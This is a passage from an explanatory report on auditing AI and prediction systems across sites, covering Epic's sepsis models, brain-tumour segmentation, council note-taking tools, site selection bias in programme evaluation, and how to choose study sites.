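Albright's studies of Kentucky showed what judges did with a risk score, whereas an audit checks the output itself. Auditors take a sample of scores, alerts or drafts and compare each one with the truth, as far as it can be established. This gives the system's failure rate but not its effect, which also depends on what staff do with the output. An audit of the Kenyan assistant's red alerts alone, for example, would have missed how often clinicians failed to act on them.

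One of the most heavily audited systems is a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs.

### Counting a warning system's errors

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases that it flags. Staff directly see only the alerts and how many of them turn out to be right, which depends on both rates and on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is.

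In this invented example, the same software has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% at two hospitals with 10,000 patients each:

| | Hospital with 2% sepsis | Hospital with 8% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 800 |
| Correct alerts | 120 | 480 |
| False alerts | 980 | 920 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 11% | 34% |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 80 | 320 |

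Alerts are three times as likely to be correct at the second hospital, although the software is no better there. The software also misses four times as many patients at that hospital, because more patients there have the condition. An evaluator could make either hospital look worse by publishing only one of these figures.

Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity, so the system catches more sepsis, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. Researchers often compare sites using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, describe it as the probability that a model gives a true case a higher score than a case without the condition. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect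 ranking.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still give misleading risks. If it assigns a 20% risk to everyone who goes on to develop sepsis and 10% to everyone else, its AUROC is 1, but a doctor who believed the percentages would badly underestimate the first group's risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop sepsis.

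### The first version of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An early audit, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

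The system caught 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. The other 660 had received them in time, so an alert could have added little to their care. Unlike most audits, this one compared the system's alerts with what doctors were already doing, though it didn't measure the system's effect.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Some of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

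The sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems when patients are sicker.

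Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital. At the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. At the other seven, where 4% to 8% had it, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but only −0.21 without the two with the most sepsis. Nine hospitals are also too few to show whether sepsis itself, cancer or general ill health explains the lower AUROC, since all three are probably common at the same hospitals.

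Patel and colleagues combined 11 results for the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). A hospital about to install the model needed a prediction interval instead, which a rough calculation from the 11 results, on a log-odds scale, puts at 0.50 to 0.78. Nearly all of that range is below what Epic had reported.

A supplier's average can also be accurate but a poor guide to how well a system will work at a particular hospital. For the Epic Deterioration Index, the score used for the New Jersey alerts, Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79, almost identical to Epic's 0.80. But the 15 results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest came from a study of only Covid-19 patients, so differences between hospitals don't explain the whole range. Results still ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the seven hospitals in a single study.

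### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and customers can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, audited the new version in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each supplied data from one large academic hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta supplied data from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland from one safety-net hospital, meaning one that serves many poor or uninsured patients. The audit covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency department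 visits.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
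| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version of the model did better than the old one at every site. Wong and colleagues could compare both on the same patients because the hospitals had kept the old model running in the background. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms. Michigan would have to flag everyone who scored 14 or more, and Emory only those who scored 37 or more. If a regulator had told all four sites to use Emory's threshold, Michigan would therefore have missed more cases. Even with every site catching 60% of cases, Michigan's false-alarm rate was four times MetroHealth's.

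MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the fewest false alarms, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at OHSU, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as at OHSU, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about half of its flagged patients would have sepsis instead of a fifth.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors had probably recognised many of them already, since the criteria required orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory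 test for infection. Still, a hospital that is slow to run blood tests will benefit less from the software, which the 60% figure doesn't reflect.

Warning times also need careful comparison. The median was 10.3 hours at OHSU and 1.9 at Emory, but half of Emory's sepsis cases began within four hours of arrival, which left little time for any warning. A warning also has to come before the doctors notice the sepsis. When warnings are timed against the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, OHSU's median lead falls to 3.4 hours, and the lead is roughly zero for a quarter of correctly flagged patients. Michigan's median barely changes, at 7.1 hours, which gives the site with the lowest AUROC the longest lead over its doctors.

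Alerts were a heavy burden at every site. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and for every score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, 20 to 34 others were not. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, which reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Why the results differed

Wong and colleagues offer three explanations. The model may be better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than the more complex ones they catch in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The two academic centres also had sicker patients who stayed longer. Finally, excluding patients without an early blood count affected some sites much more than others.

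All three are plausible, but with only four sites the data can't separate them. The academic centres had sicker patients, later infections and lower AUROCs.

Some of the difference may arise even if the model handles each kind of patient equally well at every hospital. The AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and some pairs are much easier to rank than others. Suppose that, at every hospital, the model ranks a patient with sepsis above an admitted patient without it 75% of the time, and above someone whom the emergency department soon sends home 97% of the time. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.90 at a hospital where 70% of patients without sepsis go home quickly, and 0.82 at one where 30% do.

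The real hospitals fit this pattern. The median encounter lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours at OHSU. A hospital with many brief visits can therefore report an excellent AUROC even if the model is not much help on its wards. Auditors could check for this by calculating the AUROC separately for admitted patients at each site, or by reweighting every site to the same mix of short and long stays.

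With so few sites, a rough prediction interval for a fifth health system runs from 0.62 to 0.97, so that system can't safely assume its own result will fall between 0.82 and 0.92. Two later audits found 0.86 and 0.89, near the middle of the narrower range. This is encouraging, though both audits come from the Boston area.

### When the definition of sepsis changes

In one of those audits, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals, covering 198,494 encounters over almost six months. They compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis, all of which a computer can apply to patient records.

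| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The software, patients and scores were the same, but the AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, almost as much as it varied between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. If two hospitals had published 0.94 and 0.85 under different definitions, a reader would probably have looked for a difference between the hospitals. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but a larger share of alerts are correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition.

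The definition of sepsis also affects how much sites seem to differ. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural ones, so an auditor who used only that definition would have concluded that the type of hospital hardly mattered. Under the surveillance definition, the AUROC was 0.82 at the academic hospitals and 0.89 at the smallest rural ones.

The data from Dutta and colleagues also support the point about brief visits. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Calibration was also poor, with an average gap of about five percentage points between predicted and actual risk in a population where fewer than 3% of encounters involved sepsis.

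Staff never saw the scores, so the alerts couldn't influence the diagnosis as they could in Wong and colleagues' audit. There, an alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, they can help the alert count as correct. The audit can also count a useful warning as a false alarm, if the alert leads to early treatment and the patient's organs never fail. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new model arrived, and the hospitals already had alerts from the old one. Both facts make a large bias less likely, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall rate.

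Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that measured accuracy depends heavily on whether auditors count hospital stays or individual predictions. They ran the second version silently, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method counts each hospital stay once, by its highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

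The usual method gives six false alerts for every correct one, while the hourly method gives 24. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes the model look too good, partly because it ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis triggered earlier in their stay. The hourly method is closer to what nurses experience, but it also depends on choices such as the eight-hour limit. Wong and colleagues' analysis of single scores gave much higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

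### Brain scans from 32 institutions

One might expect an AI system to work best at the sites that supplied its training data. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, could test this in a research competition for software that outlines brain tumours on scans. They sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, which ran them on 2,625 test cases without having to share the scans. Some institutions had supplied other patients' scans for training, and others were new to the models.

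The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the software's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes. If each outline covers 100 points and they share 90, the score is 0.9. Two experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it failed badly on some patients, both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones. Results varied more between institutions than between the best models, so a hospital choosing among these models would learn more from testing any one of them locally than from studying the ranking.

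Zenk and colleagues examined failed cases among the scans they could access. In some, the software had mistaken another disease for swelling around the tumour, and in others it had missed a small spot of tumour away from the main one. Such patients can appear at any site, which may be why a site's earlier participation did not rule out failures there. The councils helping MHCLG design its transcription tool should therefore expect to need an audit as much as councils that join later, even if their average results are better.

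One of the organisers checked 1,201 of the experts' outlines from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some were empty, and others marked blood as tumour. Excluding the faulty cases didn't change the results much. But if a system fails in 2% of cases, a reference that is wrong in 10% could easily hide the true failure rate.

Checking where the software disagrees with the reference helps auditors find mistakes in the reference. The 20% of cases where a leading model agreed least with the experts contained 54% of the major errors. But auditors who correct only those cases will make the software look better than it is, because they will remove many apparent failures that were the expert's fault and leave uncorrected the cases where the software and the expert made the same mistake.

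The reference outlines in this audit could have shared the system's mistakes. Many institutions made their outlines by correcting the output of earlier models, which saves a lot of work but may leave the outlines closer to what such software tends to draw.

### Note-taking tools in councils

Dozens of English councils are piloting AI note-taking in social care, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026). The evidence on how these tools perform differs in kind from the sepsis audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews recorded social workers' perceptions, not failure rates. The interviews took place in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's article *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

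Interviews can still show what an audit should look for. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools write. Social workers' views of the tools' accuracy might differ because councils differ in software, accents or kinds of interview. They might equally differ because some people check less closely, since someone who rarely listens to the recording will rarely find a mistake. Only marked drafts can show which explanation is right. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute found councils' own evaluations "limited and light-touch", and Eichler adds that these evaluations put efficiency ahead of outcomes for the people receiving care.

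Researchers have also tested language models directly on case notes. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes a study in which summaries used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described in less serious terms. Interviews can't supply this evidence about the output itself, and an average failure rate could easily hide such a pattern. But LSE points out that it is unclear which models councils are using, so the finding can't be tied to any particular council.

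An audit of the summariser at the 20 councils would need to settle the same questions as the sepsis studies. Assessors would have to agree on what makes a draft wrong, and they should count omissions separately from inventions, much as hospitals separate missed cases from false alarms. Officers would need to catch the two kinds of error in different ways. They can question an invented threat of violence when they read it in the draft, but they would notice that a resident's disability had been left out only if they remembered the interview or replayed it.

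Comparisons between sites also depend on whether errors are counted per statement or per draft. Suppose the software gets 1% of statements wrong at every council, and that errors occur independently. If a typical draft at one council contains 40 statements, 33% of its drafts will have at least one error. At a council with longer interviews and 80 statements per draft, 55% will. The system looks much worse at the second council when errors are counted per draft, although the error rate per statement is the same. Officers there do have more to correct in each draft, so auditors should publish both figures, along with the average length of a draft.

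## Whether early sites predicted later ones in other public programmes

A department that has studied the summariser at 20 councils still has to predict how well it will work at the next hundred. Studies of older public programmes show how accurate such predictions tend to be, because researchers used results at some sites to predict results at others and then checked. Those programmes dealt with job training, electricity use and schooling rather than AI, and the studies measured the programmes' effects but nothing equivalent to a failure rate.

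### Job training in four places

*Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences* (Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, 2005) uses data from four American training programmes for people on welfare in the 1980s, in San Diego, Baltimore, Virginia and Arkansas. Each programme chose its trainees by lottery. Arkansas spent $118 per trainee, mostly on group job search and unpaid work experience. Baltimore spent $953 and also taught job skills. The researchers excluded groups that some sites hardly served, such as men and mothers of young children, which left 7,916 women.

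They predicted each site's results from the other three by matching each woman to the most similar woman at those sites, separately for those with and without the training. Untrained women received no programme at any site, so a bad prediction for them had to come from differences between the women or the local economies. If predictions were good for untrained women but bad for trainees, the programmes probably differed.

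Predictions of earnings were usually more accurate for women who had worked in the past year. In San Diego, untrained women with recent work earned $181 more in the first year than predicted, an error of about 5%. Those without recent work earned $285 more than predicted, an error of 28%. Predictions were usually more accurate when they combined several sites, and with Arkansas as the only source, the $181 error grew to $1,278. Predictions were about as accurate for trainees as for untrained women, so Hotz and colleagues concluded that differences between the programmes mattered little.

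A funder, however, wants to know how much the training adds to earnings. The paper doesn't report predicted effects, but its figures imply them, because an effect is the trainees' earnings minus the untrained women's:

| First-year effect on earnings | No recent work: measured | No recent work: predicted | Recent work: measured | Recent work: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | +$360 | +$320 | +$290 | +$10 |
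| Baltimore | +$190 | +$160 | −$250 | −$260 |
| Virginia | +$70 | +$260 | +$160 | −$620 |
| Arkansas | +$330 | −$15 | −$210 | −$1,480 |

These figures are less encouraging, because the largest errors are among women with recent work, whose earnings were supposed to be easier to predict. In San Diego, the two errors for women without recent work nearly cancelled out, but in Virginia the errors for women with recent work did not. The estimates are noisy, especially for Arkansas, which had only 125 women with recent work. Still, a method could predict fairly well how many bad notes a council files and be badly wrong about how many the summariser would prevent.

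### Electricity letters at 111 sites

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) reports a much larger test. The company Opower mailed letters for American electricity suppliers that compared each household's electricity use with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. Nearly every supplier kept a randomly chosen group of households without letters, so by February 2013 there were 111 randomised trials of almost the same product, covering 8.6 million households.

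Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites. Two methods that adjusted for differences between households predicted cuts of 1.7% and 1.9% at the later sites, but the actual average was 1.3%. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

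The second method did worse because its adjustment raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. It did so because later sites had more homes with electric heating, which save more in response to the letters. Predictions for individual sites were not positively correlated with the actual effects, and only 24 of the 101 were close enough for chance to explain the error.

A prediction interval from the early sites would have had the same weakness, since it depends on later sites being comparable. Each of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%, after allowing for how often the letters went out. Of the next 100 sites, 67 saved less than 1.34%.

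### Why the first sites do better

Site selection bias occurs when the reasons a site joins a study also affect its result. Opower's founders started with people they knew, called other electricity suppliers that might be interested, and talked to 50 to 100 of them to get their first ten. Suppliers in richer, more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Investor-owned suppliers tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. Within a supplier's area, the letters often went first to heavy users, who had more electricity to save.

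Two kinds of selection made the early results a poor guide to the later ones. The selection between suppliers was mostly unintentional, because nobody yet knew where the letters would work best. But suppliers deliberately chose heavy users, which was sensible if they wanted to save as much electricity as possible.

Public bodies can differ in similar ways. Suppose 100 councils are eligible for the summariser. At 40 of them, managers regularly check filed notes, and the summariser prevents 20 bad notes per 1,000. At the other 60, nobody checks, and it prevents only 5. The average over all 100 is 11. But well-run councils are quicker to volunteer, so 16 of the first 20 have managers who check, and their average is 17. The average at the remaining 80 councils will be 9.5.

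Now suppose that all 100 councils have the same mix of residents and cases. A transport formula that adjusts for this mix would still predict 17 for the remaining 80. The formula lacks information about how each council is run.

Other evidence also suggests that effects depend on the place as well as the people. *From Local to Global* compared over 100 repetitions of a natural experiment on how the sexes of a family's children affect later births and parents' employment. Characteristics of the wider setting reduced prediction errors more than characteristics of individuals did. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) found that, in one job-counselling programme, a site's employment rate without counselling explained almost half of the variation in effects between sites. The job seekers' own characteristics didn't seem to account for this link. The quality of a council's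 existing notes might therefore predict the summariser's effects better than the council's case mix does, and assessors can measure that quality before the start date.

Adjusting for such site characteristics helps only partly. In Allcott's data, they explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites, and 61 of the 101 later sites had characteristics outside the range of the first ten. The adjustment was also unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and the whole rollout has only 20 councils.

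The bias can run the other way too. A department might start with struggling councils, where the summariser has most to improve. Or the first volunteers might be enthusiasts who already use good software and so gain little from more of it. Allcott also gives a medical example, in which two large trials of an operation on the neck's main artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation worked fairly well in the trials and its use nearly doubled, but later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside them.

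### Predictions for one school or district

Even an accurate average for all later sites can be a poor prediction for a particular one. Suppose the summariser saves an average of 6 minutes per note, and a council needs to save 4 minutes to cover the cost. If the true savings are normally distributed across councils with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, about 31% of councils would lose money by adopting it, even if the department knew the average exactly.

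Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions*, used three large trials of educational programmes to simulate a locality outside the study that must predict a programme's local effect from the published results alone. An earlier paper on the same work, *Using Rigorous Evaluation Results to Improve Local Policy Decisions* (Orr, Bell and colleagues, 2017), reported that such predictions can contain substantial errors, with a high risk of the wrong decision. Some of the error comes from real differences between localities, and some from chance in the trial itself.

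Members of the same team tried again with six trials to see whether better data would solve the problem. In *Using a Multi-Site RCT to Predict Impacts for a Single Site*, Olsen, Orr and colleagues (2023) left out one site at a time and predicted its result from the other sites. They compared a simple average of the other sites' results with two machine-learning methods, which could use data on the students, the schools, how each site ran the programme and what the programme replaced.

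All the methods were accurate for two programmes, on gang violence and mentoring, whose effects hardly varied between sites. None was accurate where effects varied a lot, as they did for charter schools and teacher training. There, the typical error was more than 0.04 standard deviations on a test, about the average effect of educational programmes on broad achievement tests. A head teacher could therefore mistake a useless programme for an average one, or the reverse. The more flexible of the two machine-learning methods usually had the smallest errors, but even those were too large. The other method sometimes did worse than the simple average.

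These trials were good enough to estimate average effects, and they recorded far more about each site than most AI rollouts do. Their results suggest that a model fitted to 20 councils is not enough to tell another council what the summariser will do there, unless the effects at those 20 are clearly similar.

### Drawing the sites at random

The most direct remedy is to draw the participating councils by lottery from a list of every eligible one, in addition to the lottery that sets their start dates. Keenness then no longer determines who goes first, and the studied councils differ from the rest only by chance.

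In Allcott's data, results from the first ten sites overestimated the average for all 111 by almost 0.4 percentage points. The spread of the results suggests that an estimate from ten randomly chosen sites would typically have been off by about 0.14 points. Choosing half the sites from richer, greener areas and half from the others would have reduced the error slightly further.

A lottery works only if the chosen sites agree to take part. Planners of a national study of American job training in the 1980s hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. If most councils refuse, the department will again be studying volunteers. It can offer reluctant councils extra training or money, and compare those that refused with those that accepted. The veterans' trial of opioid risk reviews avoided the problem by including every medical centre.

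Allcott found that, for Opower, results from randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than an unrandomised study at the site itself. If the same holds for councils, a department would do better to keep random start dates than to give them up for a wider range of councils.

### Choosing the sites on purpose

A random draw of only a few sites can easily miss an important kind of council, so researchers have developed ways to choose sites by their known characteristics.

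In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) planned where to test a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. They had one earlier trial to draw on and hundreds of possible routes to choose from, each linking workers' home districts to the places where they worked. Their method favoured fairly typical routes, because results there would be informative about many others. Testing the most promising routes and assuming the rest would respond the same way could do more harm than running no new trial.

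Gechter and colleagues also found that trials at randomly chosen sites were much less useful than trials at the best ones. But their random approach was at a further disadvantage because it used the average result to make the same recommendation for every route, while their own method could recommend the programme for some routes and not others. They also estimated the gains from their model of how effects vary, not from trials at the chosen sites. *AExGym* (2024) tested predictions of whether effects at unmeasured sites would be positive or negative, and found that choosing sites at random worked better than a method meant to pick the most informative ones.

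Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, compare choosing which sites to study to placing a few fire stations in a city. The planner first sets a limit on how much the effect could differ between each pair of sites. The method then picks the sites that minimise the sum of the limits between each unstudied site and its nearest studied one. For 20 councils, this would probably mean studying a few typical councils of each main kind.

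All these methods need a list of the sites where the programme will run, or of similar sites. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn 2026, first posted in 2025) presents a method for cases where later sites may differ from every listed site in an expected direction. For example, a planner might expect later councils to be poorer and set a limit on how much poorer. A computer picks a set of sites and finds the change within that limit that would make the set least representative. It then picks a set that would remain more representative under all the changes found so far, and repeats both steps until it can't improve further.

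Bouyamourn tested the method on a trial of smaller classes at 75 schools in Tennessee. It chose schools from a random 40, and he altered the characteristics of the other 35 to make them more disadvantaged. The table shows the average error, in test-score points, when the chosen schools were used to predict the effect at the altered ones:

| Method of choosing schools | No change | 1 standard deviation | 2 | 3 |
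|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for the expected direction | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 | 2.61 |
| Montiel Olea and colleagues | 0.37 | 3.83 | 6.95 | 8.97 |
| Random within groups of similar schools | 2.58 | 1.75 | 4.15 | 6.11 |
| Fully random | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 | 9.12 |

The protection has almost no downside if later schools resemble the earlier ones, and it is large if they don't. But the method had an unfair advantage because Bouyamourn gave it the correct direction, and he has yet to test what happens when the planner guesses the direction wrong. In a second test, using data on small loans in Moroccan villages, the method's error with a moderate change was still 2,181 dirhams a year. That was the lowest error of any method, but it was larger than the 2,006-dirham benefit found in the original study.

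A department could use the same idea without the software by making sure the first 20 councils include several with the weaknesses it expects in later ones, even if these early councils take longer to set up.

### Similar sites or varied ones

Similar sites, such as the four hospitals in South Korea's VITAL-MD trial, produce a more precise estimate, so a study can use fewer of them. They are a good choice when nobody yet knows whether a system does anything useful, when only a few sites can take part, or when the later sites will closely resemble them.

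Varied sites are better when the decision covers many different bodies and there are enough sites to include several of each important kind. One council of each kind isn't enough, because its result could reflect something unusual about that council. Variety alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. Opower's first ten sites were spread across the country and differed in ways that seemed relevant, but they still overpredicted the results at later sites. For the 20 councils, it is probably best to vary two or three characteristics that are likely to change the result, such as how the software connects and whether managers check notes.

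The same trade-off affects which results a new council should use. Suppose it will paste text across by hand, as one of the 20 studied councils does. That council's failure rate of 2%, from 200 marked drafts, has a standard error of about one percentage point. The average over all 20 councils has a standard error of about 0.2 points. But suppose the new council's true rate could differ by up to 3 points from the average and by up to half a point from the similar council's. In the worst case, the typical error would then be about 3.0 points using the average and 1.1 points using the similar council's rate.

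If neither could differ by more than half a point, the average would be better, with an error of about 0.5. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version of this. When effects may vary a lot, anyone who wants to limit a site's worst-case loss should rely only on its nearest studied neighbour. Hotz and colleagues usually got better predictions from three sites than from one. This is compatible with the proof because they matched individual women, so a larger pool also gave them closer matches.

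### When the model changes during the rollout

Opower's letters were an unusually stable product. Their tips and figures changed from month to month, but the basic design stayed the same at every site. Changes in the product therefore can't explain much of the early sites' failure to predict the later ones, which makes that failure more worrying for AI. Councils will join early or late for much the same reasons whatever the software, so an AI rollout runs the same risk of site selection bias. Opower's results can't be used to predict the size or direction of the resulting error.

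A model update can hide the bias. In the earlier example, the summariser prevented 17 bad notes per 1,000 at the first 20 councils and would prevent 9.5 at the other 80. If the supplier improves the model before those 80 join, and the new version prevents another 7.5 per 1,000 there, they will also average 17. The department may then conclude that its first councils were representative. It would discover the mistake only if it also checked the first 20 councils after the update, where the figure might be well above 17.

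According to Hotz and colleagues' theory, when a programme differs between two places, researchers can still use results from one to predict what would happen in the other without the programme, provided that they can adjust for differences in people and local conditions, but they can't predict what would happen with it unless they make further assumptions. Last year's councils may therefore still help to predict how many bad notes officers file without the summariser, but not how many they will file with a new version of it. Hotz and colleagues recommend using earlier sites that are close to the new one in time as well as in character. For AI, that means giving more weight to councils that have used the current version, even if there are fewer of them.

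Montiel Olea and colleagues treat the programme as having two effects at each site, one during the experiment and another after the programme expands. A model update is a good reason to do the same for a council that has already taken part, since its earlier result may no longer apply.

The failure rate is easier to keep up to date than the effect, which the department would still have to predict. Silent running before each council's start date gives a direct estimate of the current version's failure rate in that council, regardless of which councils volunteered first.

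## When differences between sites make the result uninformative

Whether a rollout's result is uninformative depends on the question. A department might want to know the average failure rate at the 20 councils in the rollout, the rate to expect at a 21st, or why some councils had more failures than others. Evaluators can often answer the first question well but the other two hardly at all.

### A decision rule for a new site

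The department should decide, before it sees any results, the highest failure rate it would accept at a council. It can then compare that limit with the prediction interval for a new site. If the whole interval is below the limit, a comparable council can start using the system and monitor it. If the whole interval is above the limit, the council should not start. If the interval contains the limit, the study can't show whether the failure rate there would be acceptable, and the council needs evidence of its own.

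In the earlier example, failure rates averaged 2% and the between-site spread (tau) was 0.5 in log-odds, which gave an interval of 0.8% to 5.2%. With a limit of 3%, the department can't clear the summariser for the 21st council, because about one in five comparable councils would have a true rate above that limit.

A more precise average wouldn't change this, because the councils would still differ just as much. A minister who cared only about the national total of bad drafts could reasonably approve the system based on a precise average of 2%, even though about a fifth of councils would be over the limit.

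The whole interval will fall under 3% if tau is no more than about 0.21 and the average stays at 2%, or if the average falls to about 1.1% and tau stays at 0.5. The department therefore needs better software or more uniform results, and it cannot get either by marking more drafts.

The rule also applies to effects, with "no harm" as the limit. The rough interval for a new Kenyan clinic ranged from a large benefit to some harm, so it failed too.

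All this assumes that the interval itself is sound. Six conditions can make it wrong, or too uncertain to use.

### Each site runs its own configuration

Suppose the summariser fails in 2% of drafts at councils with connected software and 6% at councils that paste text by hand. If all the councils that paste by hand are rural and none of the others are, evaluators can't tell whether the software set-up or the location caused the difference. They also can't predict the failure rate at a rural council with connected software. Evaluators can spot this problem by checking the settings log for configurations that each appear at only one kind of council. The average for this mix of councils is still valid, and so is each council's own rate.

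Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied a Swiss breast-screening programme in which each of six sites used one make of X-ray machine at a time. They ran the same commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms. With the same threshold at every site, it flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It would have missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of the 62 they had found on Siemens images.

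Radiologists found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machines, even though the AI flagged a smaller share of mammograms at those sites. Someone who saw only the flagged shares might have wrongly concluded that the women there were healthier. The AI's scores for Philips images were about ten points lower, on a scale of 100, after adjusting for age, breast density and other characteristics. The machine is therefore the most likely cause, although Blum and colleagues note that factors such as how staff positioned the women could also matter. Using a separate threshold for each machine reduced the missed cancers on Philips images from 12 to 8, but this improvement is probably overstated because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same women.

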